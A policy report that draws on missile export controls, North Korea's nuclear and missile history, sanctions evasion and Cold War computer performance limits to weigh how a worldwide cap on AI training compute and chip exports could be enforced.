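China and the United States argued over the M-11 missile for years. China promised in 1991 and 1992 to respect the guidelines, and the United States lifted sanctions in return, but it penalised China again in 1993 for sending M-11 components to Pakistan. In October 1994 China accepted the principle of "inherent capability". The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) defines this to cover any missile with enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever range and payload its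 maker advertises. Even then, Wolfsthal noted, no Chinese official admitted that this covered the M-11. The Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* reports that the group did not define "range" or "payload" until a meeting in Warsaw in the early 2000s.

Space rockets are harder to deal with, because they are well over the line and have a legitimate use. The guidelines are explicitly not meant to impede national space programmes, but the MTCR's website describes the technology in a satellite launcher as "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile. With a warhead and different guidance software, a launcher becomes a missile. Members therefore treat launchers as Category I and presume against a sale whatever purpose the buyer states. According to the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, the United States imposed sanctions over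 India's GSLV satellite launcher. India later joined the MTCR.

### Condor II

Supporters of the regime often cite Condor II, a missile that Argentina tried to build with Egypt and Iraq. After Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, its air force wanted a missile that could carry 500 kg over 1,000 km and reach the islands from the mainland, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation. Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, more than $3 billion, and Egypt acted as middleman. Both countries wanted a weapon that could hit Israel. Most of the expertise came from Western Europe, where a Swiss group called Consen coordinated some 20 firms and more than 150 engineers. By 1990 Argentina had built five prototypes.

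The project was vulnerable because it relied on European firms. Several of the main suppliers were in West Germany, France and Italy, all founding members of the MTCR, and the United States pressed those governments to make the firms withdraw. In 1988 American prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, with conspiring to export missile materials for the project. He later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds of a heat-resistant carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed his defence minister over the affair, and Egypt left the project in 1989.

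Money was running out as well. Iraq stopped paying in 1989, just after its long war with Iran. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimated that Argentina, where prices were rising by 40 percent a month, would have needed at least another $6.6 billion to continue alone. President George H. W. Bush's government told the new Argentine president, Carlos Menem, that he risked losing American credit if he kept the missile. Menem formally ended the programme by November 1990, according to a CIA report that FAS cites, and the missile never flew. Argentina then sent the hardware abroad for destruction, joined the MTCR in 1993 and gained access to American computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems.

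The MTCR helped by giving Washington an agreed standard to hold its allies to, but export controls were only part of the cause. The historian Owen Sirrs, whom NTI quotes, thinks the charges against Helmy and his associates broke up the supply network. Argentina could hardly have afforded the missile anyway, and it had an attractive offer to give it up.

### North Korea as an outside supplier

North Korea entered the world missile market in 1987, the year the Missile Technology Control Regime began, selling copies of a Soviet Scud it had obtained from Egypt. It had made no commitment to the regime. 38 North's *North Korea's Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market* (2011) identifies it as the leading exporter of ballistic missiles from then on and lists Iran, Syria, Egypt, Libya, Yemen, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan among its customers. It supplied hundreds of Scuds to four of these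 countries, according to NCNK's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*.

North Korea also supplied complete Scud factories to countries in the Middle East, according to NTI's *North Korea Missile Overview*. Production facilities are the only transfers that MTCR members rule out entirely. North Korea reportedly had orders for its longer-range Nodong missile from Libya and Iran, and possibly Syria and Pakistan, before the first successful test flight in 1993.

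More than 80 percent of North Korea's deliveries of complete missiles took place before 1994. Pollack, in *Ballistic Trajectory*, attributes the later decline to falling demand, citing first the production equipment that North Korea had already sold. He notes that the drop came about a decade before the Proliferation Security Initiative, a 2003 effort to intercept such shipments, so the initiative can't have caused it. The Asan Institute's *North Korea's Missile Supply Relationship with Iran and Syria* gives enforcement more credit, saying that North Korea moved to fewer, closer partnerships partly in response to attempts to restrict the trade. Both accounts may be right, but a fall in missile shipments is poor evidence that controls worked if the customers now have their own missile factories.

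China began as an outside supplier too, and sold missiles with a range of 2,500 km to Saudi Arabia in the late 1980s. It was easier to influence than North Korea, because it wanted American sanctions lifted and its companies earned money by launching American satellites. The United States had far less trade to withhold from North Korea. In 2000 China promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, and it no longer sells complete ones. But the group rejected China's 2004 application for membership because Chinese firms were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea.

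### How the United States relaxed the rules for drones

The 1987 threshold covers any unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, so exports of large military drones such as the American Reaper fell under the same presumption of denial as exports of ballistic missiles. Piloted aircraft have always been exempt. As the market for drones grew, American manufacturers lost orders because the rule did not bind China, which sold drones freely.

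The United States first tried to amend the shared rules, then in July 2020 changed its own interpretation of them, which required no other country's consent. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), by the assistant secretary of state responsible, set out the decision to treat drones with a top speed below 800 km an hour as Category II. Critics quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation feared this would give others more ways around the guidelines.

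A later policy went further and had officials review such drones as if they were fighter aircraft. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* welcomes the change but calls it "wholly insufficient", since rogue states now supply Russia with large quantities of drones and missiles. Russia, an MTCR member since 1995, is now buying from non-members the goods that members agreed to restrict.

In 2026 the Commerce Department also relaxed its rules for civil drones. A January measure, summarised in Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026), made sales to allies easier. The latest rule took effect on 13 August. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* explains that drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 km can now go to most destinations without a licence, unless they carry certain sensors or other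 sensitive equipment. The previous flight-time limit was 30 minutes. Part of the justification was that buyers could already get comparable drones from other countries. Missile controls still apply to drones with a range of 300 km or more, and the 500 kg threshold remains for the heaviest.

Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that China has revised its own control list to require authorisation, from 18 November, for exports of certain long-endurance drones, autopilots and engines, and to ease sales of some common civilian products. An outside supplier may therefore adopt controls for its own reasons, but it also decides when to change them.

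### Delay or prevention

Specialists disagree about how much the regime achieved. Mistry, in *Beyond the MTCR*, concludes that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but cannot ultimately prevent the state from building them. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, published on the regime's thirtieth anniversary, argues that the spread of missiles for weapons of mass destruction "has been suppressed to a remarkable degree". Another Arms Control Association article calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst".

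The outcomes partly support each view. Besides the Condor partners, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or ended missile or space-launcher programmes, and the controls hampered Libya and Syria. Karp recalls in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* that more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry in the late 1970s, so the number that carried on is fairly small. But Iran, India, North Korea and Pakistan, which were among the countries the controls most needed to stop, all deployed missiles with ranges above 1,000 km.

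South Korea's case fits Mistry's verdict best. In 1979 it agreed to a limit, imposed by the United States, that kept the range of its missiles under 180 km. The United States consented to 300 km in 2001, when South Korea joined the MTCR, and to 800 km in 2012, as the threat from North Korea grew. Clingendael (2017) describes supporters who value the regime for buying time, and they would count these decades of restraint as a success. It is hard to measure how much time the regime bought, because nobody knows how quickly these programmes would have moved without it.

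Agreement within the group has become harder. Russia has invaded Ukraine, a fellow member, and every collective decision still requires the consent of both (SIPRI, 2022).

### What would carry over to chips

A suppliers' group for AI chips could work much like the missile controls, with a common performance threshold that each government enforces through its own licences. It would also have to deal with goods whose civilian and dangerous uses are hard to tell apart. The equivalent of the complete ban on exporting missile production facilities would be a ban on exporting chip-making machinery. Scher and colleagues would restrict this machinery more tightly than chips, and North Korea's Scud factories are a good argument for doing so.

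The supply of chips is far more concentrated than that of missiles, which makes control easier. The MTCR handbook lists 20 countries that produce complete rocket systems, seven of them outside the group, whereas TSMC alone makes nearly all the most advanced processors. North Korea could do well by copying an old Scud because the missile could still destroy a city block. Chips lose value as newer ones overtake them, so even a few years' delay may matter more than it did for missiles.

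Chips are harder to control than missiles in other respects. Short-range missiles can't be combined into a long-range one, but thousands of weaker chips can work together on one training run, so a performance limit on each chip does little to restrict what a buyer can do with a large order. The customers are also mostly private companies, which buy chips in quantities that no missile exporter ever handled.

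The MTCR also does not restrict the missiles its members build for themselves. A similar group of chip suppliers might hold back countries outside it, but a worldwide compute cap would also have to restrict the suppliers' own use of their chips.

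## How North Korea built nuclear weapons and missiles despite the controls

North Korea is the only country that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and then tested a nuclear weapon. It was poor and had few allies, and other governments knew roughly what it was doing for most of that time. Thirteen years passed between the first formal finding against it, in 1993, and its first test in 2006. The response of other governments in those years matters for AI because a ban on large training runs would also depend on someone acting after inspectors reported a problem.

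### The reactor at Yongbyon

North Korea's first reactor, a small research reactor, came from the Soviet Union, and the IAEA inspected it under a 1977 agreement. Around 1980 North Korean engineers began building a second one themselves at Yongbyon, and it started up in 1986. They based it on an old British design that uses natural uranium as fuel and graphite to slow the neutrons. Export controls could do little to stop them, because such a reactor needs neither enriched fuel nor heavy water, both of which suppliers watched closely, and North Korea had its own uranium mines.

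A reactor of this kind makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it produces over a day. Running at about 25 megawatts for 250 days, it would make about 5.6 kg (25 × 250 × 0.9 grams), which is less than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, after the Soviet Union offered to sell it power reactors. New members are supposed to conclude an inspection agreement within 18 months, but North Korea's came into force only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024). The agreement was late partly because the IAEA first sent the wrong form and partly because North Korea demanded that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea. The treaty has no penalty for lateness, and North Korea's reactor was running in the meantime.

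### What the inspectors found in 1992

North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant and sent the swabs to laboratories abroad. Specialists can date separated plutonium, because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years, and reprocessing removes the americium that has built up so far. If t is the number of years since separation, then approximately:

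americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 0.05 after one year and about 0.16 after three. A single batch would have left dust of a single age, but the swabs indicated several ages, which suggested that workers had also separated plutonium in 1989 and 1991. This showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. Estimates ranged from a few grams to enough for one or two bombs.

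American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores, and samples from them might have settled the matter. The IAEA asked to inspect the sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" and reported North Korea to the UN Security Council.

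Detection had worked about as well as anyone could hope. But the UN Security Council only asked North Korea to cooperate, because China, which has a veto, opposed sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it would have taken effect, but kept inspectors away from the disputed sites. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor in a way that prevented the IAEA from working out how much plutonium earlier fuel had produced.

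President Clinton's government drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon, and its officials were confident they could destroy the reactor. But Seoul is about 50 km from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. In June, former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and returned with a North Korean offer to freeze the programme.

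### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea agreed to shut the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stop building two much larger reactors, and store the fuel rods under IAEA seal. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two light-water power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. It did not have to account for its past plutonium until construction of the new reactors was well advanced, so the 1992 discrepancy remained unresolved.

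IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor a freeze on five facilities. The freeze achieved more than any other measure against the programme. The IAEA reports that North Korea has never resumed construction of the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

The agreement did not hold. Fuel oil often arrived late, Congress disliked paying for it, and the consortium poured the first concrete for the reactors only in 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network. The inspectors at Yongbyon could not have found this because their job was to watch the five frozen facilities. American intelligence found evidence of the purchases. In October 2002, American diplomats confronted North Korean officials, who appeared to admit to an enrichment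 programme but later denied it. The United States and its partners stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

American specialists still argue about whether ending the deal was a mistake. The deal's opponents did not want to reward a government that was cheating. Its defenders reply that the centrifuges were years from producing anything, whereas the sealed fuel rods already contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Later events favour the defenders, since North Korea reprocessed the rods and tested a small plutonium device on 9 October 2006.

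The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions five days later. A second freeze, negotiated with China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and the United States, brought the inspectors back in July 2007, but they left in April 2009 and have not returned. North Korea carried out further tests in 2009, 2013, 2016 and 2017.

In November 2010 North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. Inspectors had been at the site 19 months earlier, so North Korea had probably built and tested much of the equipment elsewhere. Hecker's hosts said the hall could produce 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, more than enough to enrich the uranium for one bomb.

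### From copied Scuds to intercontinental missiles

North Korea's missile engineers faced fewer legal obstacles than its nuclear scientists because no treaty bans countries from building missiles. The engineers took apart Scuds Egypt had supplied, flew their own copies in 1984 and then developed more capable missiles.

| First flight | Missile | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Copy of the Scud-B | 300 km |
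| 1993 | Nodong | 1,300 km |
| 1998 | Taepodong-1 | Flew over Japan, about 1,600 km |
| July 2017 | Hwasong-14 | 10,000 km |
| November 2017 | Hwasong-15 | 13,000 km |
| 2023 | Hwasong-18, with solid fuel | 15,000 km |

(The last three ranges are outside estimates from steep test flights, and they depend on the weight of the warhead, which nobody outside North Korea knows.)

North Korea took 33 years to develop missiles with intercontinental range, including a pause in long-range tests from 1999 to 2006 that it accepted during talks with the United States. Foreign goods and probably foreign expertise helped. The main engine of the 2017 missiles resembles a Soviet design, and analysts disagree about how North Korea obtained it. The origin of its heavy missile carriers is clearer. In 2011 a Chinese company sold North Korea six large off-road trucks after receiving a written assurance that they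 would carry timber. The following year, the army drove missiles through Pyongyang on them.

### Evading sanctions

The first UN sanctions covered weapons, nuclear and missile parts, and luxury goods. The Security Council did not target the wider economy until 2016 and 2017, when North Korea already had nuclear weapons. It banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood, limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

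To get around these rules, North Korean agents set up companies abroad under names that hide who owns them, and use the companies to open bank accounts and buy parts. North Korea also gets oil by having its tankers meet foreign ones at sea. Both crews switch off their tracking transponders and pump the oil across, so no port records a delivery.

North Korean state hackers steal cryptocurrency, which agents can move without a bank. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Kim Sang-bae, who teaches international relations at Seoul National University, writes in his column *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that Binance, the world's largest exchange, was a later victim.

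Until 2024, a UN panel of experts investigated how North Korea got around the controls and published its findings. Russia ended the panel after 15 years of monitoring by vetoing its yearly renewal in March 2024, while China abstained (tportal, *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*). By then Russia was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, so the panel would have been investigating a government that could veto its renewal.

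Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement in October 2024 called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It works outside the UN, draws on its members' intelligence and public sources, and can do little more than publish reports. The team notified 35 countries before publishing its latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), and says it could not independently verify all the press reports it used.

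In a joint statement printed in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), the eleven governments estimate that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans still work abroad, nearly all in China and Russia. Their labour brought in $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and the North Korean government confiscates almost all their wages. Russia disguises some of the workers by giving them student visas, and others build military drones in Russian factories. North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026).

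Western governments are still adding sanctions. In October 2026 the European Union sanctioned more North Koreans and Russian entities over the weapons programmes (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). But other countries employ most of the North Korean workers.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

The IAEA now follows the programme through satellite images and whatever North Korea chooses to publish, but it can still learn a good deal. On 3 June state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at an undisclosed site. Analysts had been watching a building at Yongbyon since its construction began in December 2024 (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*), and the IAEA matched the photographs to it. The agency's resulting report, dated 28 August, puts the building's capacity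 at up to 28 cascades on two floors (The Straits Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*). A new annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, also seems to have started operating in January.

The expansion has continued since then. On 18 November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that North Korea had built the shell of another extension at Yongbyon between mid-September and late October (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026).

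VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, estimates that North Korea's total enrichment capacity is about 90,900 SWU a year, enough to produce 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium annually, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That much uranium is about 14 significant quantities, and the capacity is eleven times what Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010. The old reactor now matters much less. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) puts the plutonium from its latest batch of fuel at four to six kilograms.

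Outsiders cannot count North Korea's warheads directly. The usual estimate is about 60. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute, raised its figure from 50 to 60 within a year and thinks there is material for up to 90, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). But Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, reports a think tank's estimate more than twice as high. Satellites show that a building exists and that something in it gives off heat, but not how well the machines inside are working. They can also mislead. CSIS analysts caution against calling a North Korean facility nuclear without a visit, citing the suspected site at Kumchang-ni, where American inspectors found empty tunnels in 1999.

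### What the case shows about limits on AI

North Korea's history gives critics of a compute cap considerable support. A poor and isolated country built nuclear weapons despite a treaty, inspectors, export controls and sanctions that were all meant to prevent it. Detection mostly worked. Inspectors caught the false declaration in 1992, satellite images showed the reactor, and intelligence services discovered the centrifuge purchases. Each time, governments with the power to respond decided that the consequences of a serious response would be too severe. Sanctions have not made North Korea give up its arsenal, which it now seems to regard as permanent.

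The programme was slow, however. North Korea took 21 years from joining the treaty to its first nuclear test, and 33 years from its first Scud copy to an intercontinental missile. Supporters of chip controls would welcome a delay that long. But much of the delay came from two negotiated freezes, which North Korea could end at any time, and the governments that gained the time failed to use it.

The materials are also different. North Korea could mine its own uranium and irradiate it in its own reactor. Few states can make good AI chips, so a state evading the limits would have to keep buying or stealing them. The North Korean case is therefore weak evidence for the critics' view on the supply of chips.

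China's protection of North Korea was also unusual. Iraq and Libya had no such protector. China is North Korea's neighbour and main trading partner, and has generally preferred a nuclear North Korea to a collapsing one. The two remain close, and Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026. In the AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, China would be one of the two leading enforcers, so North Korea would lose that protection for as long as China was committed to enforcing the treaty. A country can also become a protector after a treaty is signed. Russia voted for the UN sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and 2017, then dismantled their monitoring in 2024.

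Few governments can threaten a rival's capital as North Korea threatens Seoul, so most countries that broke a compute cap would be far more exposed to attack than North Korea was in 1994. North Korea itself would be safer than it was then, because it now has nuclear warheads as well as artillery. An air strike on a data centre there, or in any of the other eight nuclear-armed states, would be more dangerous than the strike Clinton decided against. The case is strong evidence that some governments could break a cap openly without being stopped, but it is a poor guide to how many could get the chips.

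### North Korea's AI research and its chips

The best public evidence on North Korean AI comes from the country's own scientific papers. Kim Min-jung, of South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, studied papers from 2023 to 2026 by researchers at Kim Il Sung University and other state institutions. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) summarises her findings. The North Korean researchers worked on face recognition, synthetic speech and tracking objects in video. They used Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 processors and a Qualcomm phone chip, all products from 2016 to 2018. American export rules forbid sending any of them to North Korea.

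This equipment is old and modest. A P100 performs about 20 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so about fifty of them equal one H100. A thousand P100s running at full speed would need nearly five years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3. Kim Min-jung concludes that North Korea has at least laboratory servers and consumer graphics cards, but not necessarily any large AI installation. The government controls what its scientists publish, so a military laboratory might have better machines than those in the published papers.

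North Korea appears to get the chips by the same routes as other forbidden goods. In an earlier report, covered in Segye Ilbo's *국가안보전략연구원 “北 연구자들 엔비디아 GPU 다수 활용...군사용 전용 가능성”*, Kim Min-jung described private brokers in China, shell companies in third countries, cryptocurrency payments and false shipping documents. She warned that as the unauthorised trade in AI chips for China grows, North Korea will find it easier to obtain some of them.

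Lack of money would probably not stop North Korea from buying AI chips. The lowest estimate of what its overseas workers earned in 2025, $450 million, would pay for about 14,500 H100s at that year's price, not counting buildings and power supply. Running at full speed, these chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in two and a half days. Enforcers have not managed to cut off the income, so to prevent this they would have to stop the chips from being delivered.

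For now, North Korea gains more from AI systems trained by others than from training its own. Kim Sang-bae thinks it lacks the advanced chips, data and electricity to develop leading models, but can add small models to drones and missiles and use foreign ones for hacking. In August 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that North Korean IT workers were using commercial AI services to hide their identities and do their jobs. A company can close such accounts, but it cannot block the use of a model that runs on the user's own machines. The South Korean security firm Genians found that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had assembled tools for running models this way, a use that a cap on training would not affect.

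### Whether such a government would want superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book argues for a worldwide ban, respond to the North Korean objection in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* on the book's website. They write that North Korea broke international law to get the bomb but has never used it, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. They argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, and that a government that understood this would therefore have no reason to build it and would want to help enforce the ban.

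The comparison is limited because North Korea has shown restraint in using nuclear weapons but almost none in building them, and a ban on superintelligence would require restraint in building. A government that has built a bomb can still decide not to use it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, its builders would have no such choice after building it.

Much also depends on what the leaders believe. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. At those odds, the gamble is worth taking for any ruler who values the prize at more than one-nineteenth (0.05 / 0.95) of what he would lose by dying. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real odds are much worse, but many AI researchers disagree, and a ruler who expects his enemies to overthrow him has a strong reason to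 listen to the optimists.

If a ruler remains unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on force. A coalition including the United States, China and Russia would announce that it regarded any attempt at superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives, and would attack if necessary. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A closer precedent is Yongbyon in 1994, when the United States could have destroyed the North Korean nuclear site but decided that a war would be worse than the risk of a North Korean bomb. A coalition would choose differently only if its leaders feared an illegal training run more than war with a nuclear-armed state.

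## Writing a legal limit on processor performance

A law that restricts AI chips has to define which chips it covers, usually by setting a performance limit. Western governments have set such limits for computers since the last years of the Cold War, but ordinary products kept exceeding them, so governments kept raising them. By 2004 a new desktop PC scored at least thirty times the level that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. The formula now used for AI chips is better than the old ones, but Nvidia has designed chips to fall just under each version of the limit.

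### CoCom and its computer lists

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its satellites. CoCom kept a common list of controlled goods. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), it could also block individual sales by its members, which the missile suppliers' group cannot do.

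Until the mid-1980s almost any computer sold to a communist country needed a licence. How easily a buyer got one depended on the political climate. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, President Ford's government let an American company sell large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries. The Carter and Reagan governments cancelled several such sales after the invasion of Afghanistan and other disputes. Buyers of the fastest machines might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded how they used the computer, and limits on who could go near it.

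The Soviet Union responded largely by copying. From the late 1960s, it and its allies developed the Ryad mainframes, which reproduced the design of IBM's System/360 and could run its programs. IBM had announced the System/360 in 1964, and when the first copies came out in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling its successor. Soviet engineers later copied American minicomputers too. Copying saved them the work of designing machines and writing software, but they still had to manufacture the circuits, which Soviet factories did badly.

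Goodman and colleagues call the controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and say that communist countries rarely acquired and used Western supercomputers covertly. Soviet industry fell far behind in computing, but it also fell behind in many goods that nobody embargoed, so the controls can't explain the whole gap.

India instead built a supercomputer from parts it could buy. The United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales, including those to non-communist countries. India wanted a powerful Cray, but the United States would sell it only a weaker model for weather forecasting. The Indian government founded a computing centre in 1988, and by 1991 the centre had built the PARAM 8000 from many transputers, British microprocessors designed to be wired together.

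Even with PARAM, India trailed the leaders in supercomputing. *Export Controls*, the Government Accountability Office's 1998 testimony to Congress, describes the high-performance computers developed by India, Russia and China as probably limited in capability. But joining many small processors soon became the normal way to build a supercomputer, and this caused more trouble for the control system than the Soviet copies had.

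### Composite Theoretical Performance

At first the United States and Japan needed only a list of the ten or so fastest computers, not a formula. They added new models that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations a second. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had freed the first personal computers from control in January 1985, because factories in many countries were making millions of them and nobody could keep track of where they went.

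In 1990 CoCom adopted a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. It was meant to put every kind of computer on one scale, whether it worked with fractions or whole numbers, and whatever its word length, meaning the number of bits it handles as a single number. For one processor:

CTP = R × (1/3 + L/96)

R is the number of operations per second, in millions, and L is the word length in bits. An operation on 64-bit numbers counts in full, one on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds, and one on 16-bit numbers as half. When several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75 percent.

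The discount for short words was too small. Suppose a chip can do either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations in the same time. It would score 1 for the first and 4 × ½ = 2 for the second, and the higher score counted. In the 1990s, makers of ordinary PC chips added this kind of short-word arithmetic to handle sound and video. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) acknowledges that CTP overstated the scientific power of such chips by as much as a factor of two. Multimedia features could therefore move a cheap processor closer to the legal limit.

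### How the limit rose a thousandfold

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) said that advances in computing had already made fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. That same year, the United States and Japan set a threshold of 195 MTOPS. The table shows the level above which an American exporter needed a licence. From 1996, its figures apply to countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Western Europe and Japan were by then exempt, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing.

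| Year announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The last figure is 974 times the first. The limit stayed at 195 until early 1994, then doubled about every ten months on average.

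Improvements in ordinary microprocessors forced the US government to make its first increases to the supercomputer limit. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made workstations for film effects, told President Clinton during a visit that the company's desktop machines exceeded the limit. His administration raised it the next year, and then commissioned the study by Goodman and colleagues to work out where to set it.

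They reasoned that a sensible limit had to lie between two boundaries. The lower was the level of performance below which control was hopeless. They judged this by how many units of a computer existed, how small it was, how many companies made and sold it, and how long it had been on the market, and put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The upper was the least computing power needed for some militarily important job that uncontrollable machines could not do. One group of weapons research problems began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance, began at about 10,000.

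The gap between the two boundaries was closing fast. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower boundary to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so they recommended a review at least every year. The computing power needed for a given military job does not grow as chips get faster, so a limit that rises past that level no longer keeps anyone from doing the job. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray of 958 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, and mass-produced Pentium chips were about four times as powerful by around 2000.

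The upper boundary was also hard to establish. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded that neither they nor the government knew enough to say which countries could use such computers effectively for military purposes.

Clusters, which are sets of ordinary computers networked to share one job, made the problem worse. The 1995 study had barely considered them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a later report with the same title, says that builders using readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by 1999. The limit for a single machine sold to China was still 28,000 in August 2000. GAO quotes an analysis by the Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory, which warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

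A cluster was not quite a supercomputer, though. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that running one was harder than building it, because staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand unless a vendor supplied the software. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 also found clusters inferior to single large machines. The State Department nevertheless held that clusters had made effective control impossible. (Thousands of AI chips now routinely share one training run, so the makers have solved most of this problem for their customers.)

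### Foreign availability

American companies argued that if they could not sell a machine, a foreign competitor would. The government accepted this too readily in 2002. In his report to Congress, President Bush justified raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS on the grounds that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and he named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked with all ten and found that only one, the American company Unisys, was producing such a server. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, and officials said the industry had made its case informally.

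GAO had similarly found in 1998 that countries such as China could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The evidence of availability was therefore much stronger for ordinary microprocessors and clusters than for foreign supercomputers. Someone who does not sell the product needs to check claims that it is available abroad.

The United States made the 2002 change without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary group that had replaced CoCom in 1996. Members of the group can't block each other's sales, and one may sell what another has refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that they adopted the 190,000 figure that December. A single large supplier can in practice set the limit for everyone, since its partners would lose business by keeping a lower one.

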